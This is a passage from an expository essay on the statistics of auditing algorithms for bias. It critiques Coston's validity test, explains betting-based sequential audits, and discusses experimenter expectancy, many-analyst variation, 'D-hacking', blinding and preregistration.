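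The 5% limit is less reliable when the test uses several permissible outcomes. Suppose an algorithm always predicts race worse than two measures of success but better than the third. Race then ranks third out of four for everybody, which is worse than the average of 2.5 that shuffling would produce, so the algorithm passes. By Coston's definition it should fail, because it predicts race better than one of the permissible outcomes. A tester who wanted the algorithm to pass could add permissible outcomes that are easy to predict.

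### The law school results

Coston tried the method on records of US law school applicants. The main algorithm used entrance exam scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The table gives its AUC for six outcomes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The right-hand column shows the log loss from giving every applicant the same probability, equal to the share of people with that outcome.

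| Outcome | AUC | Log loss of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Final grades above the median | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | about 0.3 |
| Being white | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.50 | about 0.7 |
| Family income in the top category | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The algorithm passed the test for gender, which it predicted worst of four outcomes for 46% of people and best for only 2%. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91% of people and worst for 5%, with a p-value close to 1. Coston writes that this raises serious concerns about validity, because an algorithm meant to predict academic success is better at predicting race.

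The 91% is much weaker evidence than it looks. About 93% of the people in the data are white, so guessing "93% likely to be white" every time gives a loss of only 0.07 for each white applicant. Guessing 50% on grades gives a loss of 0.69 for everyone. The paper's error figures imply that about nine in ten people passed the bar, so a constant guess there gives a loss of about 0.1 for each person who passed. With constant guesses, race would therefore be the best-predicted outcome for every white applicant and the worst-predicted for everyone else. Those groups make up 93% and 7% of the data, very close to the 91% and 5% that Coston reports for the real algorithm.

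The average losses lead to the same conclusion. Coston reports that the algorithm's log loss was 0.50 lower for race than for grades, but a constant guess already produces a gap of 0.44. Coston repeated the test with squared error and took the matching result as a sign of robustness. Squared error has the same problem, since the reported gap is 0.19 and a constant guess produces a gap of 0.18.

An algorithm could pass only by predicting grades about as confidently as one can predict that an applicant in this sample is white. An algorithm working from an exam score and college grades is unlikely to do that. Failure was therefore almost certain whether or not the score was related to race, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

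The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The score put a random white applicant above a random non-white one 89% of the time, but put a student with good first-year grades above one with poor grades only 63% of the time. So Coston's worry about this algorithm is reasonable, though the test adds little evidence for it. The AUC comparison also has weaknesses. Grades may depend on which school a student attended, as Coston notes. If high-scoring applicants go to more selective schools and compete with stronger classmates, their grades will understate how well the score predicts ability. The dataset is also missing some records, particularly for non-white applicants.

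Coston recognises the base-rate problem and argues that separate calibration solves it. Calibration does correct one distortion. The algorithm's raw scores predict an outcome that half of students achieve, so they are badly wrong as estimates of the chance that someone is white. Without calibration the algorithm passed the test for race, and Coston rightly distrusts that pass. But calibration also moves the predictions towards the base rate, which gives a low prediction error for a lopsided outcome even when the score contains no information about it.

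The family income result in the paper's appendix shows this happening. About 8% of applicants came from the top income category. The score was almost useless for identifying them (AUC 0.54), yet the algorithm failed the test, with a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of people. That is also the share of people outside the top category.

Coston also tested a version of the algorithm trained against an adversary, a second model that tried to infer each applicant's race from the first model's internal data. This training lowered the AUC for race from 0.89 to 0.64, about the same as for bar passage (0.65) and final grades (0.62). The new version's scores also correlated less with race than with any of the three measures of success, but it still failed the test, with a p-value near 1. Coston concludes that the adversarial training did not establish discriminant validity, but almost any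 algorithm would probably have failed the test on this sample, so it is unclear whether the training worked.

Coston ran a negative control on the procedure by treating final grades as impermissible and first-year grades as permissible. The algorithm failed, as it should have. But about half of students are above the median on each measure, so this control could not expose a problem with outcomes that are rare or very common. A control that used being born in January as the impermissible outcome would be better. About one person in twelve is born in January, and an admissions score should contain no information about it, so a sound test would pass the algorithm. The arithmetic for family income suggests that this test would fail it. One repair would be to compare how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome, instead of comparing the raw losses.

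### COMPAS

Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its fairness to Black defendants has been disputed since 2016. Earlier researchers had found that a defendant's age and prior offences predict reoffending about as well as more complicated models, so Coston tested whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts that a defendant is under 25. COMPAS failed the test, with a p-value near 1, and so did an algorithm that Coston trained on the same records.

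Base rates could again account for the result. In the standard version of this dataset, about 21% of defendants are under 25, and about 45% were arrested again within two years. At those rates, a constant guess has a log loss 0.17 lower for youth than for re-arrest. Coston reports a gap of 0.14 for COMPAS, so the score narrows the difference slightly. The nearly equal AUCs, 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for youth, are some reason to suspect that the score mostly picks out young defendants, but the test adds no support for that suspicion.

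The comparison by race is a fairer test, since about half the defendants are Black. Its p-value was 0.0255. Coston was testing two hypotheses and used Holm's correction, which lowers the p-value threshold when there are more chances of a false pass. The threshold was 0.025, so COMPAS narrowly failed. Without the youth comparison, which had little chance of succeeding, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed on race. Coston calls the result tenuous, and it shows how much can depend on which hypotheses a tester includes.

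Coston also acknowledges that re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime, because many crimes go undetected and police enforce the law more heavily in some places than in others. An algorithm could pass the test by predicting re-arrest better than race does, and still be predicting where the police patrol. The data also cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend, while courts use such scores on all defendants, including those they then detain. Coston states that passing does not make an algorithm fair or ready for use, and warns developers against adjusting a model, or the choice of proxies, to make the model pass.

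### Auditors who keep checking the result

Coston's test uses a fixed dataset, but many auditors collect evidence as they go and use the results so far to decide whether to continue. For example, an auditor might submit 50 applications from each sex, find a gap that is not quite significant, and submit 50 more. This violates the ordinary p-value's assumption that the sample size was fixed in advance.

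Each look at the data is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a tool is perfectly fair and the significance threshold is 5%, the chance of at least one "significant" result rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps looking at the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A critic can exploit this by stopping at the first significant gap, while a vendor can stop when the gap is still not significant.

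An auditor can avoid the problem by betting. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to fairness audits, using mathematics from the 1930s and 1940s. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on the tool's decisions before seeing them. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to make money if the tool is fair. If the £1 grows into a large sum, that is evidence that the tool is unfair.

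Suppose the auditor starts with £1. In each round, the auditor draws one man's application and one woman's at random and bets half of the money they have left that the man will do better. The money grows by half if the tool passes the man and rejects the woman, shrinks by half if it does the reverse, and stays the same if it treats both alike. When men and women have equal pass rates, wins and losses are equally likely, so the auditor's average wealth stays at £1.

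Suppose the auditor wins twice, loses once and then wins eight times, ignoring rounds in which nothing changed. The two wins take the £1 to £1.50 and then £2.25, and the loss cuts it to £1.13. Seven more wins bring it to £19.22, and the eighth to £28.83. The auditor can declare the tool unfair on reaching £20, because the chance of ever getting there against a fair tool is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, an auditor who always stopped at £20 would average more than £1, which the rules of the game make impossible. The same reasoning works for any threshold, so an auditor who wants at most a 1% risk of a false alarm would wait for £100.

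This limit covers the whole audit, however long it lasts. The auditor can check the total after every case, stop when money runs short, or resume a month later. The only strict rule is that the auditor must place each bet before seeing the result. The running total also measures the evidence, much like a likelihood ratio. An auditor who has to stop at £8 has suggestive evidence but has not met the standard.

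Staking half is too much when the difference is modest. If the imagined tool passes 45% of women and 57% of men, an auditor who kept staking half would slowly lose money, because recovering from one loss takes nearly two wins. With a stake of about 24%, the auditor could expect to reach £20 after roughly 210 pairs. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it after each result and keeps it at or below half. The formula can also switch the bet to women, so the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which group is worse off.

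Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit-default records and US census data, using models they had made unfair. They compared it with two ways of repeating an ordinary test on each new batch of data. In the first, the auditor uses the same significance threshold every time. This was occasionally faster than betting, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. In the second, the auditor halves the threshold for each new batch, which kept false alarms down but usually took longer to detect the unfair model. Betting stayed within its guaranteed error rate and was nearly always the fastest at any given rate of false alarms.

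They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 cases, as might happen when a company updates its product. All the methods took longer to detect the unfairness. The version with shrinking thresholds now sometimes exceeded its error limit, while the betting method did not.

The number of cases needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. It grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes a little over four times as many cases. The auditor also needs cases drawn at random, or at least needs to know how likely each kind of person was to be included, so that the calculation can give more weight to people who were less likely to appear.

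The basic betting test checks whether the two groups' rates are exactly equal. An auditor who keeps betting for long enough will eventually win a large sum even if the rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Winning shows that a gap exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Chugg and colleagues also warn that any poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding faults that are harder to check, such as problems with where the data came from.

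### Tolerances and limited access

Regulators usually allow some difference between groups. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an auditor who must decide whether a gap exceeds a tolerance of five percentage points. The auditor queries the system one case at a time and compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap below it. The audit ends in a rejection or an acceptance when one fits sufficiently better than the other. If this hasn't happened after 4,000 queries, or by the time the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

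Their models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they compared the results for men and women by two standards. Statistical parity requires similar rates of positive predictions for both sexes, while equal opportunity requires similar rates only among people who actually earned more than $50,000. One model, trained to satisfy statistical parity, had a gap of 0.4 percentage points by that standard but 32 points by equal opportunity. A vendor using the first standard and a critic using the second could each audit that model correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

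The auditor needed far more queries when the gap was smaller. On one dataset, where the parity gap was 17 points, it needed about 190 queries on average to reject a model from its yes-or-no decisions. On the other, where the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,350, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. Most audits were inconclusive when the gap was near the tolerance. For example, a model with an equal opportunity gap of 7.5 points exceeded the tolerance, but only 20% of runs rejected it, and the rest were inconclusive.

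The auditor would have done better in that last case by using the whole sample of 3,362 people, which gave the right answer every time. But the researchers had calculated the right answer from those same people, so the sample's accuracy there shows little. The comparison on the 9-point gap is more informative. A fixed sample of 4,000 was right every time, while the sequential audit was right 75% of the time and inconclusive the other 25%.

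Vendors often let outsiders see only the final decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tried giving the auditor the model's probability scores, or the raw numbers (logits) from which it computes them. With logits, detecting the 9-point parity gap took about 710 queries instead of 2,350. But for a model that did comply with equal opportunity, audits of the decisions usually ended in acceptance, while audits of the logits tended to be inconclusive. An auditor who uses scores to save queries is also testing a proxy for the legal standard, because two groups can have different average scores and identical pass rates if the differences lie far from the cut-off.

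The method from Pitsiorlas and colleagues lacks the error guarantee that betting provides. At each stage it chooses whichever gap best fits the data already collected, which is like choosing the stake after seeing the result. They present their stopping thresholds as practical settings and do not promise a particular error rate. In one of their tests, the auditor wrongly rejected a compliant model in two of 20 runs, though 20 runs are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen.

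### Choosing the next case from the last result

So far the auditor has chosen when to stop but has drawn the cases at random. Many real testers also choose what to try next. Someone who notices that a system handles a career break badly will submit more applications with career breaks, as red teams do when an attack starts to work. This finds failures efficiently, but the failure rate among cases picked for their difficulty can't be used to estimate the rate among applicants in general. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave up on estimating averages and asked what else an auditor can conclude from such cases.

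The test sets up two opposing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that the system performs adequately for every group that makes up at least a given share of its inputs, such as 5%. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a group for which the system performs inadequately within a set number of cases, such as 40. The auditor bets against both. Enough winnings against the model's hypothesis show that the system performs inadequately for at least one such group, while enough winnings against the auditor's hypothesis mean that the system has passed this particular audit.

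Suppose adequate performance means being right at least 85% of the time, and the auditor suspects the system is right only 60% of the time for people returning to work. Each correct decision multiplies the auditor's money by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Each error multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. Five errors and five correct decisions turn £1 into about £24, so ten cases are enough to reject the hypothesis that the system is adequate. The auditor can switch to a different group at any point and keep the winnings, because no choice of group gives an advantage if the system is adequate for all of them.

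Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiment on 448 difficult science questions. They simulated a system that was good at biology and physics but worse at chemistry by varying amounts, and repeated each audit 100 times. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. A more realistic auditor started without that knowledge and trained a small neural network on the results so far to predict where the system would fail next. This auditor found weaknesses far more often than auditors who followed a fixed plan.

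In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. The adaptive auditor identified the weak categories and concentrated on them. An audit that reported only the overall figure would have passed the system against their 83% threshold, even though 11 categories fell below it.

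The claim that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion from as few as 20 cases therefore applies only to finding a serious fault, with an auditor who looks in the right place early. The faults in the main experiment were also artificial, and both experiments measured whether a system performs well enough, not whether it is biased. A system that is right 86% of the time for women and 99% of the time for men would meet an 85% standard for both, while one that is right 80% of the time for everybody would fail it. To test for bias this way, an auditor would have to build the comparison between groups into the score for each case.

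### When a pass supports a claim of robustness

A test takes longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor's budget of cases runs out. An auditor who has found no fault in 30 cases might still find one on the 35th, and the first 30 results would look the same either way. In their main experiment, the auditor could begin to bet on a pass only after using up the budget of 40 cases. Each correct answer could then multiply the auditor's money by at most 1/0.85, so reaching £20 would take at least 19 correct answers in a row.

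A pass also means little if the auditor was weak. In the chemistry experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Strictly speaking, they made no error, since the systems had passed those audits, but a vendor could easily present the result as proof that the product was sound. Stronger auditors needed more cases before they could pass a system that had no weakness, because they were better at finding where it did worst.

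Zhou and colleagues also prove that a pass can support the broader claim if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find an inadequate group when one exists. With such a strategy and a large enough budget, a system passes the audit if and only if it is adequate for every sufficiently large group. In theory, an auditor can meet this condition by sampling at random from everyone who uses the system while steadily improving a prediction of where it fails, but not by drawing only on the vendor's examples of unbroken careers.

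The proof concerns what happens as the budget grows without limit, but real audits stop after a few dozen or a few hundred cases. An auditor who wants a pass to count as evidence should therefore show how likely the audit was to detect a fault with the number of cases it used. The auditor can measure this by planting a fault in copies of the system and counting how often the audit finds it. If the audit finds the fault in 95 of 100 altered copies, a pass by the original is good evidence against a weakness of that kind and size, but if it finds the fault in only 30, a pass is very weak evidence.

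Auditors often write their own test cases or generate them with a language model. Zhou and colleagues point out that the audit's conclusion then applies only to the mix of people in those test cases. Passing an audit also shows fairness only for groups above the chosen minimum size. If an employer has 100,000 applicants a year, its hiring tool could pass an audit with a 5% minimum group size and still wrongly reject every member of a group of 4,000.

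## How testers' expectations and choices change the result

A betting audit keeps its guaranteed error rate only if the auditor's hopes don't influence decisions after each bet. Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about how easily experimenters influence the people and animals they study. Later researchers studied the choices analysts make once they have the data, and AI developers make many such choices when they test for bias.

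### Experimenters who found what they expected

In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published an experiment in which students showed people photographs of faces and asked them to rate how successful each person pictured had recently been, from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Earlier raters had placed the faces near zero on average. Rosenthal and Fode told some students to expect an average of +5 and others to expect −5, but all of them read out the same instructions. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, gives the results as +4.05 for the first group and −0.95 for the second.

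*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes three experiments of this kind, with 30 experimenters and about 375 raters. In each one, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any experimenter who expected low ones. Since they all used the same words, the experimenters must have conveyed their expectations in some other way. Later researchers found that a tape recording of the experimenter's voice was enough to produce the effect, and that a screen between experimenter and rater halved it.

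Expectations affected animals too. In an experiment described in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968), 12 psychology students each taught five rats to run a maze. The rats were all of the same strain, but half the students believed theirs came from a clever line and half believed theirs came from a dull one. The "clever" rats learned better, and some of the "dull" ones wouldn't leave the starting position. The students with "clever" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently, so the expectation may have changed how the rats behaved, not just what the students recorded. After one of the rat studies, Rosenthal told the students about the deception. Those with "dull" rats were interested in how he had fooled the others but insisted that their own rats really were dull.

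A tester who improvises a conversation with a chatbot reads each reply before writing the next message, and could lead the chatbot towards the expected answer without noticing. That tester is closer to the position of Rosenthal's students than one who uses a program to submit a fixed set of applications to a hiring tool. The program has no expectations to convey, and the tool can't detect a tone of voice.

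Early results can strengthen an expectation. Rosenthal describes a study in which 12 experimenters each tested six people. The first two were accomplices, who gave some experimenters the expected ratings and others the opposite. Experimenters who first received the expected ratings also got more of them from the four genuine participants who followed. The groups were tiny, but *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* raises a similar concern about researchers who check the evidence as they collect it. Tests based on betting remain statistically valid when an auditor looks early, but an auditor who has seen the running total may still ask the next question differently.

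The effect of experimenters' expectations varied with pay and pressure. Among 36 experimenters who received little or no pay, those who expected higher ratings tended to get them. Among 30 whom the researchers had offered more of an incentive, or had told more openly to bias the results, those who expected higher ratings tended to get slightly lower ones. Rosenthal suggested that some of them were resisting what felt like a bribe. A student's fee is very different from a vendor's sales, so this is weak evidence about commercial testers.

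T. X. Barber and other psychologists repeated the photo experiment and mostly found no significant effect, according to *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021). Rosenthal replied that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance, and that the pooled results still pointed to an effect, though probably a smaller one than he had first reported.

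Chow objected that each of the original students had collected ratings under a single condition, whereas an experimenter compares at least two. Chow had 20 students show 146 people a mixture of smiling and sad faces, and told the students to expect an overall average rating of +5, 0 or −5. People rated the smiling faces higher than the sad ones by 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points in the three groups, and the differences between the groups were not significant. This is partly reassuring for a tester who compares men with women, because an influence that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. But Chow's students expected a particular average, whereas people who test for bias usually expect a difference between the two scores. Chow did not examine the effect of that expectation.

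*Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) reviewed 345 experiments on the expectations of teachers, therapists, employers and laboratory experimenters. In a typical research area, 39% of studies found a significant effect in the predicted direction, far more than chance would produce. The average effect was small in laboratory interviews and very large in animal learning. Doctoral dissertations, which researchers can find whether or not the results were interesting, showed about half the effect that other studies did. Experimenter expectancy is therefore real, but published studies probably exaggerate it, and the first photo experiments are a poor guide to its size.

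Holtz also concludes from the dispute that psychologists knew how to replicate a study but did so mainly when a result contradicted their beliefs. Uneven checking distorts results even if each check is sound. Suppose a bias test catches a faulty tool 80% of the time. If a vendor accepts any pass but repeats the test once after a failure, in case something went wrong, the faulty tool's chance of passing rises from 20% to 36%.

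### One dataset and 29 analyses

An experimenter's manner can't change a finished dataset, but analysts still have to choose how to analyse it. In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited many research teams to test, from the same data, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

Sixty-one analysts in 29 teams took part. Silberzahn and colleagues report the answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means that dark-skinned players get more red cards. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If referees sent off light-skinned players in 40 of every 10,000 appearances, the median estimate would imply about 52 for dark-skinned players, the lowest 36 and the highest 116. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect in the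 expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor the quality ratings from their peers readily explained the spread in results. With only 29 teams, however, a correlation has to be above about 0.37 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest influence of belief. The analysts also knew that other people would compare their work, and presumably none of them had a product to defend.

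The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis adjusts for. *One data set, many analysts* argues that the question was too vague. It left open which players were of interest, and whether to adjust for their league, their position or the referee's experience. Some of the teams were therefore answering different questions, and their estimates would have differed even if nobody had made a mistake.

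An analyst testing the imagined hiring tool faces the same choice. If more women than men have taken career breaks, an analyst who compares all applicants finds that women pass less often, while one who adjusts for career breaks finds no difference. Both results are correct, since the first concerns disparate impact and the second bears on disparate treatment. But someone who chooses between them after seeing both can easily find a respectable reason to prefer the one they expected. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, not the uncertainty from the analyst's choices.

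### How a developer can pass by accident

AI developers have more choices than the football analysts did, because they also build the system they are testing. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how a developer can, on purpose or without realising it, arrive at a discrimination test that a system passes although it discriminates in use. D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, is the reverse of the usual data dredging, because the developer keeps trying until a difference disappears.

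Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a hiring tool, each of which would pass 60% of men and 50% of women in the long run. The developer tests each version on a fresh sample of 200 men and 200 women, looking for a measured gap under five percentage points. Each version has about a 15% chance of meeting that target by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten meets it is about 80%. If the developer then releases the lucky version, they may sincerely believe it is the fairest.

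Black and colleagues showed how this can happen with real mortgage records from the Boston area. They trained four common types of model while keeping the gap between men and women small. Developers usually split their records at random into one part for training and another for testing, so they repeated the process with ten different random splits. In a second experiment, they trained and tested the models on records from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then tested them on records from a more rural area nearby. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

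| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one selected split | Gap in Suffolk County | Gap in the more rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average, but it looked like the fairest of the four on the selected split. A developer who had made only that split would have had no reason to doubt the result. Black and colleagues picked the split on which logistic regression did best, so the comparison shows that such a reversal can happen, not that it happens often. They repeated this on German credit records, where logistic regression's gap fell to 0.8 points on its best split. That example is less persuasive because the four average gaps were all between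 8.1 and 9.2 points, so logistic regression was hardly worse than the rest.

The move to the rural area is more worrying, because every model's gap grew and a developer could not have predicted this by averaging over any number of splits of the Suffolk County records. Every gap also grew when Black and colleagues trained four models on census records from California and tested them in Tennessee. In both cases, the fairest model in the original location was not the fairest in the new one.

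Developers in the United States have a good legal reason to compare many models. Even if an employer can justify a practice that has a disparate impact, it can still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. Developers can find such an alternative by comparing models, but the more they compare, the more likely it is that the model with the best fairness score got it by chance. Black and colleagues recommend checking fairness scores with repeated data splits and confidence intervals, as developers already do for accuracy scores. They note that courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and they want companies that claim to be fair to meet a comparable standard.

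### Settings, measures and conversations

A developer's test result may also stop applying once users change the product's settings. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to make pictures of a white woman, an Asian woman, a Latina woman and a Black woman. They varied the guidance scale, a setting that users can adjust, from 3 to 13. Higher values keep the picture closer to what the model learned in training, and lower ones give more novel images. A separate program then scored each picture for sexual content.

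At a setting of 3, the four groups had similar scores. As the setting rose, the scores for Latina women climbed quickly while the other groups' scores stayed low, and from 7 upwards the gap was very large. A developer who tested only at 3 could truthfully report almost no gap, but a user unaware of the test could create a large one by moving a slider. Zollo and colleagues suggest searching for risky settings before release and recommending safe ones.

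The result depends on the scoring program, which might rate a picture of a Latina woman as more sexual than a similar picture of a white woman. Such a bias could have widened the gap at the higher settings, though it would not easily explain why the scores were close at the lowest one. Having people rate a sample of the pictures without seeing the prompts could have settled this.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the settings. Zollo and colleagues also had five language models summarise 250 invented CVs for a social work job, each under names typical of four ethnic groups. By ROUGE, a standard score for how closely a summary matches a reference text, every model treated the groups almost equally, and Llama-2-7B did best overall. But when another language model acted as a hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it invited white candidates more often than Black or Hispanic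 ones, by about 5%. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%. Measures chosen to suit the task, such as the tone and length of the summary, also favoured Gemma-2-2B. A gap of 5% among 250 CVs is not large, and no real manager took part, but the example shows how a developer who relied on ROUGE could pick the less fair model.

Zollo and colleagues found reversals in conversations as well. One of two models gave more toxic replies than the other when hostile questions about gay people came first, but less toxic replies when the questions followed a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Rankings also changed depending on which model the red team used to write the hostile questions.

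These are single cases, so we can't tell from them how often a tester's choices decide the outcome. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, counted such cases for general performance, though not for bias. Oh compared up to 20 leading models in pairs on each of ten public benchmarks. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average led by more than a negligible amount, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In over half the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check. On one benchmark with 57 subjects, the failure rate was about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all of them, so adding tasks of the same kind didn't help. Anyone comparing the bias scores of several models could run the same three checks without collecting new data.

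### Keeping testers from knowing

One remedy for experimenter expectancy is blinding, which means hiding from testers any information that suggests which result to expect. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that blinding was uncommon in those fields, and that studies without it tended to report larger effects and more significant p-values. They write that observer bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm a prediction. All three conditions apply to a vendor's employee who judges which of a chatbot's replies are condescending to women.

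*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites an analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis, in which a lack of blinding increased the average effect by about 40%. However, researchers who don't use blinding may be careless in other ways, which could also affect their results. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* avoids that problem because the same person measured nerve connections with and without blinding, in research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease. The measurements hardly changed, but the difference between the diseased and healthy groups was significant only when the assessor knew which was which.

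So even a slight distortion can change the conclusion if the result is near a threshold. When the true effect is large, the distortion may not matter. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a review of research on how animals treat outsiders, concludes that most unblinded results in that field are probably sound, because the effects were much larger than the distortion. A tester who finds that a tool passes 60% of men and 30% of women needs blinding less than one deciding whether women's pass rate is 79% or 81% of men's.

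Some AI evaluations already use blinding. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, hides the names of two models until a user has voted for the better answer. Zollo and colleagues used blinding to look for the source of bias in a simulated manager's decisions. They had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names, then added the names before the manager saw the summaries. The decisions became significantly less biased, which suggested that the summaries were the main source of the bias. Human raters are harder to blind when a reply mentions the person's sex or religion. A tester can delete the obvious words, but the topic or style may still reveal the person's group.

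### Writing the test down first

Preregistration, or committing to a plan beforehand, is meant to limit the choices that produced 29 answers to one question about football, which blinding does not affect. *Replication After Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat other people's experiments, reports that some of them record in advance what will count as success. They hope this will help when a replication fails, since critics can always say that the researchers did it badly, and it is hard to judge whether they did without knowing what the result should have been. To preregister a test of the hiring tool, a vendor or a campaign group would have to write down which applicants it will test and how many, which version and settings of the tool it will use, which covariates it will adjust for, and what pass rates would count as a failure.

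A dispute about clairvoyance shows how preregistration can guard against false findings. The psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people could guess where an erotic picture would appear on a screen 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* describes three new studies. The planned analysis of the first found no such ability. An exploratory analysis of the same study found an oddly low success rate of 49.48%, which a researcher with no registered plan might have reported as evidence that people tend to guess wrong. In the third study, the rate across 217,800 trials with erotic pictures was 50.07%, well within what chance would produce. The large samples also helped, so the case can't show how much preregistration achieved by itself.

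Black and colleagues want developers to preregister their fairness tests, but they acknowledge that preregistration has important limits outside experiments. A developer that already holds the data can run the test privately, see that the tool passes, and then register the plan. Black and colleagues also want developers to record every analysis they run before choosing a model, and they propose that a regulator test the model on an invented population that the developer has never seen. Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if developers can submit to it often enough, so the regulator would have to keep changing it.

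A tester who can't justify a single analysis in advance can report all the reasonable ones. One analyst can do this by writing a program that runs every combination of covariates, measures and settings and shows the full range of results. If women do worse in nearly all of them, critics will find it hard to blame the analyst's choices. If the answer changes with one choice, such as whether to adjust for career breaks, readers know which choice to debate. Testers can abuse the method by padding the list with analyses that give the answer they want, which is a reason to draw up the list before seeing the results.

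### Opponents who design the test together

Preregistration holds testers to a plan, but a vendor can register a plan to test only applicants with unbroken careers. An opponent would object to that plan at once, and an adversarial collaboration gives the opponent a say in the design.

Ceci, Kahn and Williams (2023) worked this way in *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*. Psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had argued that universities mostly treat women scientists fairly, while economist Shulamit Kahn had documented inequities in her own field. The three spent more than four years reviewing research from 2000 to 2020 on academics in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to permanent posts, and challenged one another's reading of it throughout.

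The results varied across academic life. Women and men did equally well in grant funding, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation, and women had an advantage in hiring. The evidence showed bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, although the salary gap was much smaller than people often claim. A critic who looked only at teaching ratings, or a defender who looked only at hiring, could have written a confident paper that was wrong about academic science as a whole.

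Ceci, Kahn and Williams also accepted that wider social obstacles may hold women back even where they found equal treatment. Other researchers need not accept their conclusions. It is hard to say how much the collaboration changed, because nobody knows what Ceci and Williams would have concluded without Kahn. They also reviewed existing studies, which is easier to do jointly than running a new experiment.

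Opponents can agree on a method and still get different results. In the 1990s, Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who had found evidence that people can sense an unseen stare, ran a joint study with Richard Wiseman, a sceptic who had found none. They used the same equipment and the same pool of participants, and each ran half the sessions. Schlitz again found an effect and Wiseman again did not. The experimenters themselves may have influenced the results, and they had not agreed on a way to prevent this. The vendor and the campaign group could avoid this problem by having a program submit the applications. They would still have to agree to include men and women with and without career breaks, and each side would have to say beforehand which result would change its mind.

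### Room for exploration

Holtz is sceptical about preregistration because he fears that ambitious researchers will keep trying to confirm their theories and simply switch to "more boring hypotheses" that are safe to register. Similarly, a developer that must register its bias tests may choose the ones it has always passed. A plan written before the campaign group received complaints would also have left out career breaks, because the group learned about them from those complaints.

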